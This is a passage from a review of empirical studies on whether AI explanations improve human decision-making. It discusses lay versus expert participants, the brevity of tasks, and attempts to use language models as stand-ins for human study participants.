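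Cortiñas-Lorenzo and Doherty point out that producing an explanation can teach people more than receiving one, and that explanations can hinder learning when they draw attention to misleading patterns. For example, a trainee who learned from a model's explanation that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia would be worse off.

### Short tasks, lay participants and weak explanations

Defenders of explanations can object that many of these experiments were poor tests because they paid members of the public to make unfamiliar decisions for a few minutes, often with explanations that were hard to interpret. *An Overview of Empirical Evaluation of Explainable AI (Xai)* confirms that experiments commonly recruited people online in place of the intended users, and that many used simplified, fictional tasks.

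The objection about lay participants is weaker now that radiologists, neurosurgeons, dermatologists and factory inspectors have taken part in controlled comparisons. Their results are better on average than the public's, but range from no significant gain to a fivefold reduction in errors, so expertise alone is not enough to make explanations useful.

Better explanations have not consistently improved people's decisions. Explanations written by experts brought no significant gain in the study by Bansal and colleagues, and fluent text from language models has often increased reliance on wrong answers. The best evidence that better explanations can help comes from Shu and colleagues, who changed only the training of the explanations and found that people's decisions improved.

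The objection about short tasks remains largely unanswered. The radiologists each saw 20 written cases, and the volunteers who judged texts made fewer than nine decisions on average. In a real job, people might learn over months where a system fails and which explanations to ignore. They might also stop reading the explanations once the work becomes routine.

Long trials with professionals are expensive, so some researchers have tried to replace participants with language models. Shu and colleagues trained explanations on decisions from a language model that imitated people, instead of on the volunteers' decisions, and the resulting explanations were at least 8 points less effective with real readers. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* gave Chen's tasks to models that can read both text and images. On the occupation task, the models were so accurate without advice that they had little room to improve,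 which made them poor substitutes for people who needed help.
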